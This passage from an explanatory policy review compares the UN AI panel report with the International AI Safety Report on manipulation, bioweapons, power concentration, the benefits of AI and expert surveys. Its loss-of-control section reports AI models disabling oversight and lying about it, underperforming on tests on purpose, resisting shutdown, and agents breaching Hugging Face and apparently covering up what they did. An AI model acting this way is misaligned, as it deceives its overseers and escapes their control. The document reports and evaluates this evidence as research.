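However, participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the researchers give them. Somebody who wants to sway an election has to reach voters first, which often costs more than writing the message. Voters also hear from the other side. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation with AI is widespread, or that it works better than manipulation without it. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-made. This figure could be too low, since people and software both miss a lot of AI-made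 content, but it would have to be far too low to reverse the conclusion.

The UN Panel is not entirely consistent on this subject. Under a main heading that AI "can erode the shared reality", it refers to documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections. It is more guarded in a later passage, where it describes fake recordings of a head of state urging people not to vote in a primary, and 82 deepfakes of public figures that researchers found in 38 countries over a year. It also discusses Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference. But the Panel says that experts disagree about how to describe such cases, and that the Romanian dispute is partly about which candidate a platform's algorithm promoted, which has nothing to do with deepfakes.

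The Panel goes further in its list of unsettled areas, where it calls the path from individual conversations to effects on whole societies "poorly understood" and gives the erosion of people's ability to tell truth from falsehood as an example. The list seems a better guide to the state of the evidence than the heading, and an official who quoted only the heading would overstate what the Panel knows.

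#### Biological and chemical weapons

Neither report cites a case of anyone using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. The concern comes mainly from tests of knowledge. In one study, an OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at finding what had gone wrong in virology lab procedures. This surprised people because troubleshooting depends on practical experience, which they had expected to be hard to get from text.

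Knowledge tests don't measure whether a novice could use the answers, so researchers run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with only the internet. Having volunteers make a weapon would be illegal or reckless, so the tasks are usually harmless ones that need similar skills. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used models that are now old. Bengio and colleagues cite a newer study in which Anthropic tested its own model and found that it gave substantial help when it had no safeguards. They write that larger studies need to confirm such results.

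Even if AI gives a would-be attacker real help, the attacker still has to get equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures. Experts disagree about how much these obstacles still protect us. Governments may know more, but much of the relevant research is classified.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against this kind of misuse. OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence of danger. Anthropic's tests neither showed nor ruled out that its model had crossed the company's danger threshold. Requiring proof of safety makes sense when the possible harm is this severe, but safeguards adopted because of doubt aren't evidence that the models make such misuse easier.

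Specialised tools for biology have received less attention than chatbots and may have weaker safeguards. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers have also used an AI model to design the whole genome of a virus, although it infects only bacteria.

The UN Panel reaches much the same position in far fewer words. It writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The Panel's mandate does not cover what a state's own weapons programme might gain from AI.

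#### Concentration of power

The Safety Report has no section on this risk, but it mentions related risks, such as AI shifting income from workers to company owners, or a small group secretly tampering with a powerful model during development and so gaining influence over what it does.

The UN Panel covers the subject at much greater length. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world shares the remaining 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and all others 13. At several steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. The Panel's examples are ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them.

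The computing figures are measurements, but they cover only publicly known clusters and record where the machines are, which is not always where their owners are. A caption elsewhere in the same report omits these limits and puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at close to 75%. That may well be roughly true, but a count of known clusters is not enough to establish it.

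The predicted consequences of concentration are mostly projections. The UN Panel writes that concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", and it worries about governments that depend on models they can neither build nor inspect. The economic argument is familiar from other industries, where a dominant supplier can charge more. The political argument is plausible, but the Panel doesn't cite a case in which control over frontier models has let a company or a state weaken a democracy. Its case is stronger on surveillance, because AI already helps governments and businesses monitor whole populations.

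#### Environmental costs

The two reports can't be compared on environmental risks because the 2026 edition of the Safety Report doesn't cover them. The UN Panel writes that AI is driving up energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, demand for critical minerals, and electronic waste, and that the global South bears a disproportionate share of the damage. It gives no total for any of these.

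This gap is strange because the environmental impact is physical and in principle easy to measure. It exists because nobody has a standard way to measure and report that impact across a system's whole life, from mining the minerals to scrapping the hardware. The report's best indication of scale is yearly capital spending by the largest data-centre companies, which is projected to rise from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026.

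Using less electricity per answer won't necessarily solve the problem, because it makes models cheaper to run, and people may then use them so much more that total consumption still rises. Economists call this a rebound effect, and the Panel raises it only as a possibility. The Panel's planned brief on the environment may provide better figures before the comprehensive report does.

### Contested: loss of control

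Experts disagree more sharply about loss of control than about anything else in the Safety Report. Some think it could end in human extinction. Others find this implausible because they expect either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that people would notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

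The laboratory findings are less controversial than the conclusions people draw from them. In one experiment, researchers told a model to pursue a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and gave false answers when asked about it. In others, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when given information that a high score would lead to restrictions. The UN Panel draws on similar work when it writes that models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

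The experiment shows that the model can deceive people, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. The model was told to reach a goal at all costs, so a sceptic can fairly object that it was more or less following orders. Bengio and colleagues accept that such behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. But real users also give careless instructions, and a rare failure would still happen often across hundreds of millions of users.

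All of this is harder to study because some models now detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In one set of tests, a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results are weaker evidence than they seem, though bad results are still informative. The problem also affects risks other than loss of control, because developers use tests to judge whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

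In February, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that current agents failed at long tasks and that models could not reliably copy themselves to new computers. The first point is much weaker now. Google's November report describes an attack that ran from start to finish without people, the sort of long operation that agents used to fail at.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was also a different sort of evidence from a staged experiment, because the agents got into real systems. The UN Panel offers two interpretations of it. Its "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what models can do. The more worrying interpretation is that current training methods may produce agents that have their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and cover up what they do.

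Better security would largely fix the problem if the first reading is right. Under the second, it would help for a while, but agents that understood a safeguard might eventually plan around it. The Panel doesn't choose between the two readings, and both could be partly true. It concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from a single breach, though the Panel adds that researchers had seen agents pursue goals their makers didn't intend on other occasions too.

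The July report's list of unsettled areas doesn't include loss of control, though it probably should. Researchers have shown that models can deceive people in tests, and one group of agents has broken into a real company, but neither fact settles whether people could permanently lose control of a more capable system.

### Do future risks crowd out present harms?

The critics at Umeå University complained that the UN report favours catastrophic risks over the harms of existing systems, a criticism that applies more to the Safety Report. The 2026 edition dropped several present harms, such as bias, and its remaining coverage emphasises future risks. The longest section in its chapter on risks, at about eight pages, is on loss of control. The section on deepfakes and other criminal content is about five pages long, although it has some of the strongest evidence of actual harm.

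Bengio and colleagues explain that they concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI because scientific understanding is weakest there and officials most need help with uncertainty. On that view, a longer section means that a subject is harder, not that it is more important. This is a reasonable way to plan a scientific review, but a minister is likely to assume that the longest section covers the biggest problem.

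The UN Panel covers far more present harms. Two of its seven chapters of findings are about human rights, democracy, culture and children, and it discusses discrimination, surveillance and the neglect of most of the world's languages. It gives the example of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in that language, and patients who had received intravenous antibiotics have been told that they had received insecticide. Such mistakes could kill somebody, even though they don't involve frontier capabilities.

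The launch had a different emphasis from the report. In the press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio spoke about deceptive AI and said science cannot guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned more broadly that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Someone who followed the launch but didn't read the report could easily have missed how much of it is about language, children and rights.

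Present and future harms are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. A fully automated cyberattack was still a future risk in February but had become a present harm by November. The harm from deepfakes grew because image and voice models improved. Some remedies, such as a duty to report incidents or access for independent testers, would help with both present and future harms.

Other measures would help with only one kind of risk. Testing for knowledge of virology does not help a patient who gets a dangerous translation, and a specialist who spends a year on those tests cannot spend it on translation errors. It is quite possible that attention to frontier risks takes resources away from other problems. But neither report measures how money or expertise is divided between the two kinds of risk, so there is little evidence for the complaint.

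Any ranking by strength of evidence, including the one in the table, can also place a harm low simply because few people have studied it. The UN Panel points out that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich countries and deals mostly with English. Evidence of a harm to Tigrinya speakers, for example, may be thin for this reason. Officials in poorer countries have good reason to treat "little evidence" as a sign that more research is needed, and shouldn't be reassured by it.

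## What benefits do the expert reports expect, and under what conditions?

The Safety Report says little about the benefits of AI, so most of what officials learn about them from these assessments comes from the UN report. Governments commissioned the Safety Report to cover risks, so its limited coverage of benefits doesn't mean that its writers expect few of them. The UN Panel's mandate covers opportunities too. As a result, officials have only one committee's reading of the evidence on benefits, whereas two groups have reviewed much of the evidence on risks.

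The UN Panel calls the gains from AI "real but conditional". It thinks they are clearest where a tool does one well-defined job inside an institution that already works. Access to AI achieves little if people don't use it, or if nobody can act on what it produces.

### Health, science and farming

The Panel's best example is eye screening in southern India. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors catch the damage in time. An AI system that grades photographs of the retina has helped screen more than 600,000 people. The Panel credits the system and an existing network of hospitals and clinics with saving thousands of them from blindness.

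Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked how well the system worked in everyday use. They took a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had three eye doctors grade each photograph. Among the readable photographs, the system correctly identified 97% of the severe cases. It rated the other four as moderate, which also leads to a referral, so none of these severe cases was missed entirely. About half of the patients it classed as severe did not have severe disease. That is reasonable given how few severe cases it missed, but it uses up appointments. The system also couldn't grade about a fifth of the photographs.

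Brant and colleagues measured accuracy and referrals, not blindness. In their sample, 3.7% of patients with readable photographs had severe disease, so they estimated that the programme had referred at least 22,200 such people. Without treatment, around half of eyes with the most severe form go blind within five years. The Panel's "thousands" is therefore plausible if most of those patients went to hospital and were treated, but the researchers did not follow them to find out. Several of the researchers worked for Google, which helped to develop the system. Still, publishing accuracy figures after a product is in use is good practice, and few companies do it.

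Besides the software, the programme had technicians who took the photographs and specialists in the hospital network who could treat the patients it found. In a district without an eye surgeon, the same system would mostly identify people whom nobody could treat.

Some of the Panel's other health evidence is weaker. The Panel writes that an AI assistant in a national health app reached 93% accuracy when assessing patients, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Its source is a trade-magazine item about a product from Sber, the Russian bank where Panel member Andrei Neznamov is a managing director. The Panel does not name the company or the country in its text. No public evidence connects Neznamov to the passage.

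The Panel prefers specialised tools for diagnosis because regulators already have procedures for approving them, and it considers general-purpose chatbots better suited to paperwork. But patients also take health questions to chatbots, and reportedly one in four chatbot conversations already concerns health or wellness.

In science, the Panel's main example is AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and over 3 million researchers use them. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so the predictions help scientists who design drugs or study antibiotic resistance. The number of users is good evidence that scientists find AlphaFold useful, but it doesn't tell us how many patients have benefited, because a promising drug still has to go through years of trials. (Since the Safety Report counts such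 models as general-purpose, AlphaFold is not a clear-cut example of a specialised tool.)

The Panel's summary overstates another result. It says that "self-driving" laboratories, where AI chooses and runs the experiments, have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold. The later chapters give the same figure for data throughput, the amount of data a laboratory collects in a given time. Collecting data ten times faster won't necessarily mean finding useful materials ten times faster, and many officials will read only the summary.

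In farming, AI systems combine weather, soil, satellite and market data to warn of crop failure or hunger. Monitoring platforms track food security in more than 90 countries, and automation can cut reporting time from weeks or months to hours. The Panel cites evidence from 12 countries that when early warnings triggered help, households ate more varied and regular meals and sold fewer of their possessions to get by. Much of this benefit presumably came from the cash and food, and the Panel doesn't estimate how much AI added. A government also needs money ready to send when the warning comes.

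The Panel's figures run only to May 2026, so they leave out most of the year's advances in mathematics. The Panel reported that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. AI systems have since gone beyond test questions to work on unsolved problems.

Developers of general-purpose models produced much of this work, so the Panel's emphasis on specialised tools already looks somewhat dated for mathematics. But mathematics needs few of the conditions that medicine does. A computer can check a proof, and a correct proof is complete once it is written down, whereas a discovery in biology usually begins a long process.

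### Education as a test case

Several research groups have run randomised trials of AI tutors, so education is a good place to check the Panel's claim that benefits depend on how people use a tool. The results range from a large gain to a large loss.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that the Panel describes at most length. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints but held back the answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version that gave hints raised them by 127%.

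The researchers then took the tools away and tested everyone. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues found that these students had used it as a "crutch", so they got through the exercises without learning the methods. Students with the guided tutor largely avoided this harm, but according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, their test scores only matched those of students who had practised on their own.

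The Panel presents these results under a heading about "durable learning" and correctly reports that the guided version reduced the harm, but it omits that the students who used that version did no better on the later test. A reader who sees only the 127% figure will probably think the students learned more, when the gain was in what they could do with the tutor's help.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most encouraging of the newer results, from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes within each school and grade, and teachers in those classes used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teachers planned the lessons and wrote the opening questions. Pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and each lesson ended with a class discussion and a summary.

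Pupils in these classes gained about 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) This would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress in eight weeks. That figure is so large because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically progress slowly, by roughly 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The estimate of 0.26 is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03, which is almost no gain, to 0.49.

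An organisation outside Google wrote and ran the tests. But the comparison can't separate any effect of Gemini from the effects of other changes, because the Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, pair work and a new routine, while the other classes continued with ordinary lessons. Google acknowledges this, writing that the intervention "is not a technological fix".

Stronger pupils gained the most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting level. On that pattern, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below would gain only about 0.06. A ministry that bought the tutor to help pupils who had fallen behind could widen the gap between them and stronger pupils.

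The trial in Tennessee lasted much longer and had a more modest result. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools over two years. During daily catch-up sessions in mathematics, some year groups practised on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. These pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what researchers would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor.

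Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for its help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. This makes it hard to tell from the trial whether the tutor would have helped pupils who talked to it properly.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan puts more weight on another figure from the same trial, a gain of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. This higher figure is a legitimate estimate of the gain for pupils who stay in the programme, though one would expect Khan to prefer it because he founded Khan Academy. The lower figure is more useful to a school district, which has to plan for all its pupils, including those who leave partway through. Even the lower gain could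 be good value, because the programme cost about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring has an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars.

Low use is a problem elsewhere too. In two trials that *Access is Not Enough* (2026) covers, nearly half of the children given an AI reading tutor without extra support never opened it, even though schools had set aside time for it. Adults who sat with the children and encouraged them raised use by only a few minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low note that achievement didn't improve.

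A trial at Harvard had a much better result. Kestin and colleagues (2025), whose work Oreopoulos and Low summarise, taught undergraduates one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another through an AI tutor built for the course. The students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor. But they took the test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later.

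The teacher's role probably explains part of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Sierra Leonean teachers built their lessons around the tutor, while in Tennessee each pupil decided whether to ask it anything. The quality of the teaching pupils would get without AI matters too. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and older teaching software also tended to help most where ordinary instruction was weak. The trials differ in so many other ways, including their length and the pupils' ages, that nobody can say how much either factor contributes.

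So the Panel's general claim is quite well supported here, though some of the evidence it cites is weaker. The Panel says pupils gain from AI tools when teachers are well prepared, but it cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a scheme that gave cheap laptops to schoolchildren. An education ministry would learn more by asking a supplier how many minutes a week pupils really use the tutor and how they do on a later test without it.

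### Why faster work need not mean faster growth

The economic evidence has a similar gap between performance on a task and the result people care about. The UN Panel cites experiments in which AI helped people do well-defined writing, coding and consulting work faster or better, but these gains don't necessarily mean that a whole economy will grow faster.

If an accountant spends a tenth of the week writing letters and AI halves the time this takes, the accountant saves 5% of the week. But if the slowest part of the job is waiting for clients to send their documents, the firm may not finish more accounts. Economists call such a step a bottleneck, and even a very capable system can't raise output much while one remains.

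Firms also have to spend money before they see results. While they retrain staff, organise their data and restructure the work, measured productivity may stagnate or even fall. It rises later if the investment pays off. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Factories had electric motors for decades before they became clearly more productive, because their owners first had to redesign them around the motors. The productivity gains from computers were similarly delayed.

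The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over weak national productivity figures. But the figures would also be weak if AI were never going to have much effect on growth, so we can't tell from them whether large gains are still to come.

This partly explains why forecasts vary so much. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years. The bank Goldman Sachs projected in 2023 that AI would raise the world's gross domestic product (GDP) by 7% over a decade, about ten times as much. GDP, unlike total factor productivity, also rises when firms invest more, which explains some of the gap. Most of it comes from the different assumptions forecasters have to make about how many tasks AI will be able to do, how quickly firms will adopt it, and how easily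 it can replace people in the work that remains.

The Panel writes that forecasts "span an order of magnitude" (a factor of ten), but one of its examples, a scenario where machines eventually do all work, lies far outside that range. Output in that scenario rises roughly tenfold. Wages fall sharply, and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do about 80% of tasks. An economy could therefore become very rich while most people in it lost their main source of income.

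The Panel also cites a large survey of economists and other forecasters, who disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI. In its main text, it presents the median answer, 1.2% a year by 2030, as AI's contribution to productivity in the United States. In a footnote, it describes the same figure as productivity growth, without attributing it to AI. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution would be smaller, because productivity also grows for other reasons. An official should check the original survey before using this number in a speech.

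### Jobs in the United States and Denmark

Employment has fallen by roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations AI could affect most, relative to other workers. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats the difference as evidence that the effects of a technology can depend on institutions.

These two findings don't establish that, though it may be true. The American figure is for a narrow age group, and an average across workers of all ages could be close to zero even if the youngest were losing out. It is also a relative decline, so it doesn't mean that 15% of these young people lost their jobs. American employers had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, such as higher interest rates. The Panel doesn't identify which Danish institutions might have protected workers, so a labour minister wouldn't know which ones to copy.

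Company announcements are not very reliable either. The Panel warns of "AI washing", where firms exaggerate their use of AI, especially when they blame layoffs on it. An employer may prefer to tell investors that it is automating rather than admit that it hired too many people.

Over the long run, new kinds of work have replaced old ones. The Panel cites research finding that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940. This is reassuring about the number of jobs, but the change took 78 years, longer than a career. The finding also reflects earlier technologies. An AI system that could learn new kinds of work as fast as people do would break the pattern.

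Most of this research comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The Panel cautions that policy based on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. The International Monetary Fund found that fewer jobs in poorer countries are exposed to AI, which could mean less disruption, but also that these countries are less ready to use AI.

### What forecasters expect

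The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes forecasts of how much longer or better people might live with AI, which the UN report lacks. It presents Wave 10 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with proven records of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, respondents made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

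| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| World life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10, 2040 | 5.44 (2025) | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |

The difference is more than a million deaths a year. But many respondents doubted that new treatments discovered by AI would reduce deaths much in the near term. They blamed most of the deaths on poverty and poor health systems, because these diseases already kill far fewer people in rich countries. Several expected AI to help mainly by making poor countries richer.

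The same experts were not very hopeful about that. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects annual growth in advanced economies to reach 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. For emerging and developing economies, the median forecast is close to 6%, no higher than their average in the 2000s. Countries have often grown richer by moving workers from farms into factories, and some respondents thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. If so, the countries where the most deaths could be prevented would gain the least from faster growth.

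The range around these medians is also wide. The median expert saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would be at least 10% in 2050, a rate at which an economy doubles in about seven years. For emerging and developing economies, the corresponding figure was 11%.

Respondents also estimated how much Americans value chatbots by forecasting how much money the average user would want in return for giving up access for a month. The median expert forecast was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users pulls this average up, so a typical user would probably accept much less. Such benefits hardly appear in GDP, which counts what people pay for chatbots rather than what chatbots are worth to them.

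These are judgements, and no one will be able to check some of them for decades. The gap between the slow and rapid columns may not be purely an effect of AI, because respondents may have imagined worlds that also differed in other ways, such as how peaceful or well governed they were.

Almost nobody expected people to become much more satisfied with their lives, and no median forecast of the world average exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. That average has barely moved in over a decade, despite a pandemic and a surge in inflation. Some respondents thought the new wealth would go to too few people to change the average, and others worried that people who no longer had to work would lose their sense of purpose.

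## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

Of the survey results, officials are most likely to have heard that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. The figure dates from 2023, and the question also covered outcomes other than extinction. Other organisers asked other groups similar questions and got a median answer of 25% in one case and about 50% in another. When a team in London asked researchers to name their biggest worry in their own words, only about 3% named a threat to humanity's existence.

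These results conflict less than they seem to, because the organisers approached different people and asked them different things.

### Where the 5% comes from

The figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, part of a series led by Katja Grace at the research group AI Impacts. Her team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. Respondents estimated the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace, 2025, *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*).

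A respondent could therefore be picturing a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. Grace accepts that the answers don't show how much of the 5% reflects literal extinction, and she mentions some evidence that it is a small part.

The 1,321 people who saw this version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half answered 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which pulled up the mean. Both numbers are correct, so a speaker can choose the one that better supports their argument.

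Grace's team randomly gave the other respondents one of two slightly different versions of the question, one about people's inability to control advanced AI and one limited to the next 100 years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

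The bigger problem with quoting the 5% as what researchers think today is that it is based on answers from three years ago. Grace ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon".

### Asking about worries instead of odds

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, argues that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. It also points out that the 2023 survey was run by an organisation focused on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

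Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and calls them rough estimates. But she argues that every policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future. She adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this was false even if no individual percentage is reliable.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers to take a survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and received 4,260 usable responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

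The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by careless or inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy.

It is a useful corrective, but it doesn't contradict the 5%, because a question about respondents' single biggest worry doesn't measure how likely or how bad they think the other dangers are. Someone who worries most about their mortgage can still believe there is a small chance of a house fire and want a smoke alarm.

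The 3.4% also looks smaller than it should, because the team used so many categories that only about a tenth of respondents named even the most common worry. They counted "alignment and control" (whether AI will do what people want) separately, at 4.0%, and had other categories for advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12% at most, since some answers may fall into more than one category. It is just as fair to merge the categories about how people use AI, as O'Donovan and colleagues do elsewhere, and that gives nearly 25%. Whether or not the categories are merged, researchers worried more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

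The paper goes further in its conclusions and urges policymakers to work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That advice doesn't follow from a count of worries, because a danger that few people name first may still deserve attention if it would be severe enough.

Respondents' worries also varied with their expectations for the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype.

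The answers are older than the paper's date suggests. Tech Brew (2025), reporting an earlier version of the results, noted that the team had finished its work before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the 2024 sceptics may have changed their minds since, though the survey can't show how many.

### Researchers are mostly positive about benefits

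In the same survey, 54% of researchers said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. The paper combines the first two answers into a "large majority" of 87%. That is accurate, but a minister who hears only the combined figure would probably think that all 87% were enthusiastic about AI, when a third of the sample said the benefits and risks are about equal.

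The British public was much less positive in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. Only 57% said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 28% said the risks are greater. The gap was wider on whether AI could improve people's lives at all. 36% of the public thought it couldn't, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. The researchers were particularly hopeful about education and work.

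Researchers know more about the technology, but they also chose to make a career of it, and either fact could explain their optimism. Researchers and the public were much closer on harms. Both most often picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. After those, the public worried about worse customer service, while researchers worried about people spending less time with each other.

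A question about the balance of benefits and risks can't distinguish people who expect little of either from people who expect a lot of both. Bao and colleagues looked at risks and benefits separately in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. About 41% of the scientists saw high risks and high benefits, twice the share of the public who did. Another 21% were simply positive. "High risks and high benefits" is probably the best short description of the field's mood, which neither "experts are worried" nor "experts are optimistic" conveys.

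Researchers who hope for large benefits from AI may also want to slow its development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. "Slowing or stopping" covers anything from a few more months of testing to a permanent ban. An official would need to know how many researchers favoured each option, and whom the organisers asked, before treating the result as support for any particular policy.

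### Who answers, and who doesn't

Most people who receive a survey ignore it, which biases the results if those who reply think differently from those who don't. If 15 of 100 researchers reply and their median answer is 5%, the median for all 100 could be zero, because the other 85 might all have said zero.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their London survey, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are right. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team used the answers of 4,260 (4.3%). Grace's figure of 15% for her own 2023 survey likewise counts everyone who answered any question. The fairest comparison is between people who finished, who made up 14% of those invited to Grace's survey and about 5% of those invited to the London one.

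A higher response rate helps, but it matters more whether the people who replied were typical of those invited. Grace's team checked this in several ways. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about extinction had no special reason to open it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

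This last check is the most convincing, because it removes most of the people who might have taken part out of concern. The team also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to give higher estimates, so a more representative sample might have been slightly more worried. These findings don't rule out bias from researchers who refused on principle. When the team gave non-respondents a chance to explain why in 2024, only 12 did, and two of them said they disapproved of what such research might lead to.

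Selection can also make a sample too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Grace's survey at least began with a broad list of names. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) instead put nearly the same question to people who had come to an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. Most of the gap probably reflects who goes to an event about AI and extinction. But the wording also differed slightly, attendees chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

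Expert groups are also self-selected. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a poll before the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so the lowest matched the typical researcher's estimate in 2023.

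That is roughly what one would expect, because people who think the risk is tiny don't often spend their careers on it, and those who do are unlikely to be invited. Some people within AI safety also complained that the guests came disproportionately from one circle within the field. The poll is a good source on what that circle believes, though even there the answers vary enormously. A headline that "AI experts see a 25% chance of extinction" would be badly misleading. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and was more concerned about disempowerment.

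### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, wording had its most striking effect on forecasts of when machines could do all human work. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

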